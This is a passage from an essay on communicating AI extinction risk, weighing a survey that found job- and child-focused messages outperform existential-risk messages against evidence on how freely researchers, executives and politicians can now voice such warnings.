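The best evidence against Soares comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want stronger AI rules. They share his fear that AI could cause extinction but doubt that saying so will mobilise the public. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

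In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages picked at random and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times. Messages about jobs did best, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk did worst.

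According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The wording of individual messages also mattered. One odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, so the existential risk theme might have done somewhat better or worse with three different sentences about extinction.

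A deeper limit is that the method measures only how messages compare. A message that everyone finds slightly weaker than the others will lose every comparison, just as a useless one would. The test can't show how many people a message about extinction would move to act, and people who say they intend to sign a petition may not sign it.

Coxon's post warning of extinction drew more attention than almost anything written about AI and jobs. That does not necessarily refute the finding, because Trippenbach and colleagues had said that bold warnings attract attention which then fades. Nobody has yet shown how many of those who saw the post went on to do anything. The midterm campaigns fit the finding better, because candidates chose to campaign on jobs, bills and children. There is also some evidence against it. A campaigner who had spent a year at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development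 of advanced AI, reported in the discussion of Soares's essay that the indirect approach had failed there. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI art had shared PauseAI's material, and nobody took it up.

### Voters and officials

Much of the disagreement comes from having different audiences in mind. A campaigner wants many people to take a small step, such as writing to a senator, and may reasonably lead with whatever gets them to do it. An official deciding what a law should require needs an accurate account of the danger, even if it is dull.

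Suppose that out of every 100 people, a message about jobs persuades six to write to their senator and a message about extinction persuades three. A campaigner who wants more letters should use the message about jobs. But those six people will ask for retraining schemes and limits on layoffs. A senator could give them what they want by passing a good employment law and still leave companies free to train a model that nobody can control. The message about extinction would produce fewer letters, but they would be about that danger.

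An expert in a private meeting has less excuse for changing the subject. If a researcher who fears a loss of control talks only about bioterrorism, the official will conclude that researchers mainly fear bioterrorism, and may fund work on that alone. This is close to what Kuran calls knowledge falsification, even if everything the researcher says about bioterrorism is true. The message test provides no evidence about such meetings, and endorsements from security professionals provide little evidence about voters. Talking about jobs to someone who cares about jobs is not dishonest, as long as the speaker really is worried about them and gives a straight answer when asked about their other worries.

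### Who can now speak safely

Senior scientists and executives used to lose standing when they talked about extinction, and now they lose almost none. OpenAI put Christiano on its board while he was saying that most people could die. Heads of rival companies competed to agree with Amodei. Politicians can also speak somewhat more freely. In 2025, Soares knew members of Congress who praised his book privately but would not endorse it in public. A year later, a conservative senator called the same danger frightening on the record.

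Ordinary staff at AI companies have also become freer to warn in public. In 2024 the current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names, while in 2026 more than a thousand people across the industry signed a letter about pacing AI development. But the 2026 signers asked the government for help and accused nobody, and Hubinger said his employer was trying its best. Accusing a particular manager is still riskier, and whistleblower laws cover only some such reports. Coxon criticised Anthropic by name only as he left. Because he said he was leaving the industry altogether, his case won't show whether another AI company would have hired him.

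Critics now dismiss worried AI researchers less often for having read too much science fiction and more often for trying to sell something. The second charge is harder to answer, because researchers can sound like they are advertising a powerful product whether they praise their company's caution or criticize its recklessness. It most affects the employees who know the most about the technology.

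The new freedom could also shrink again. One commenter on Soares's essay wrote that Greta Thunberg's angry speech to world leaders had an impact in 2019 that it would not have today. Many AI warnings now also come with dates. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, and Christiano of three years. If nothing has happened by then, critics will be able to quote these dates against them, as they can quote Good's guess of 1978, even if both men judged the risk correctly.
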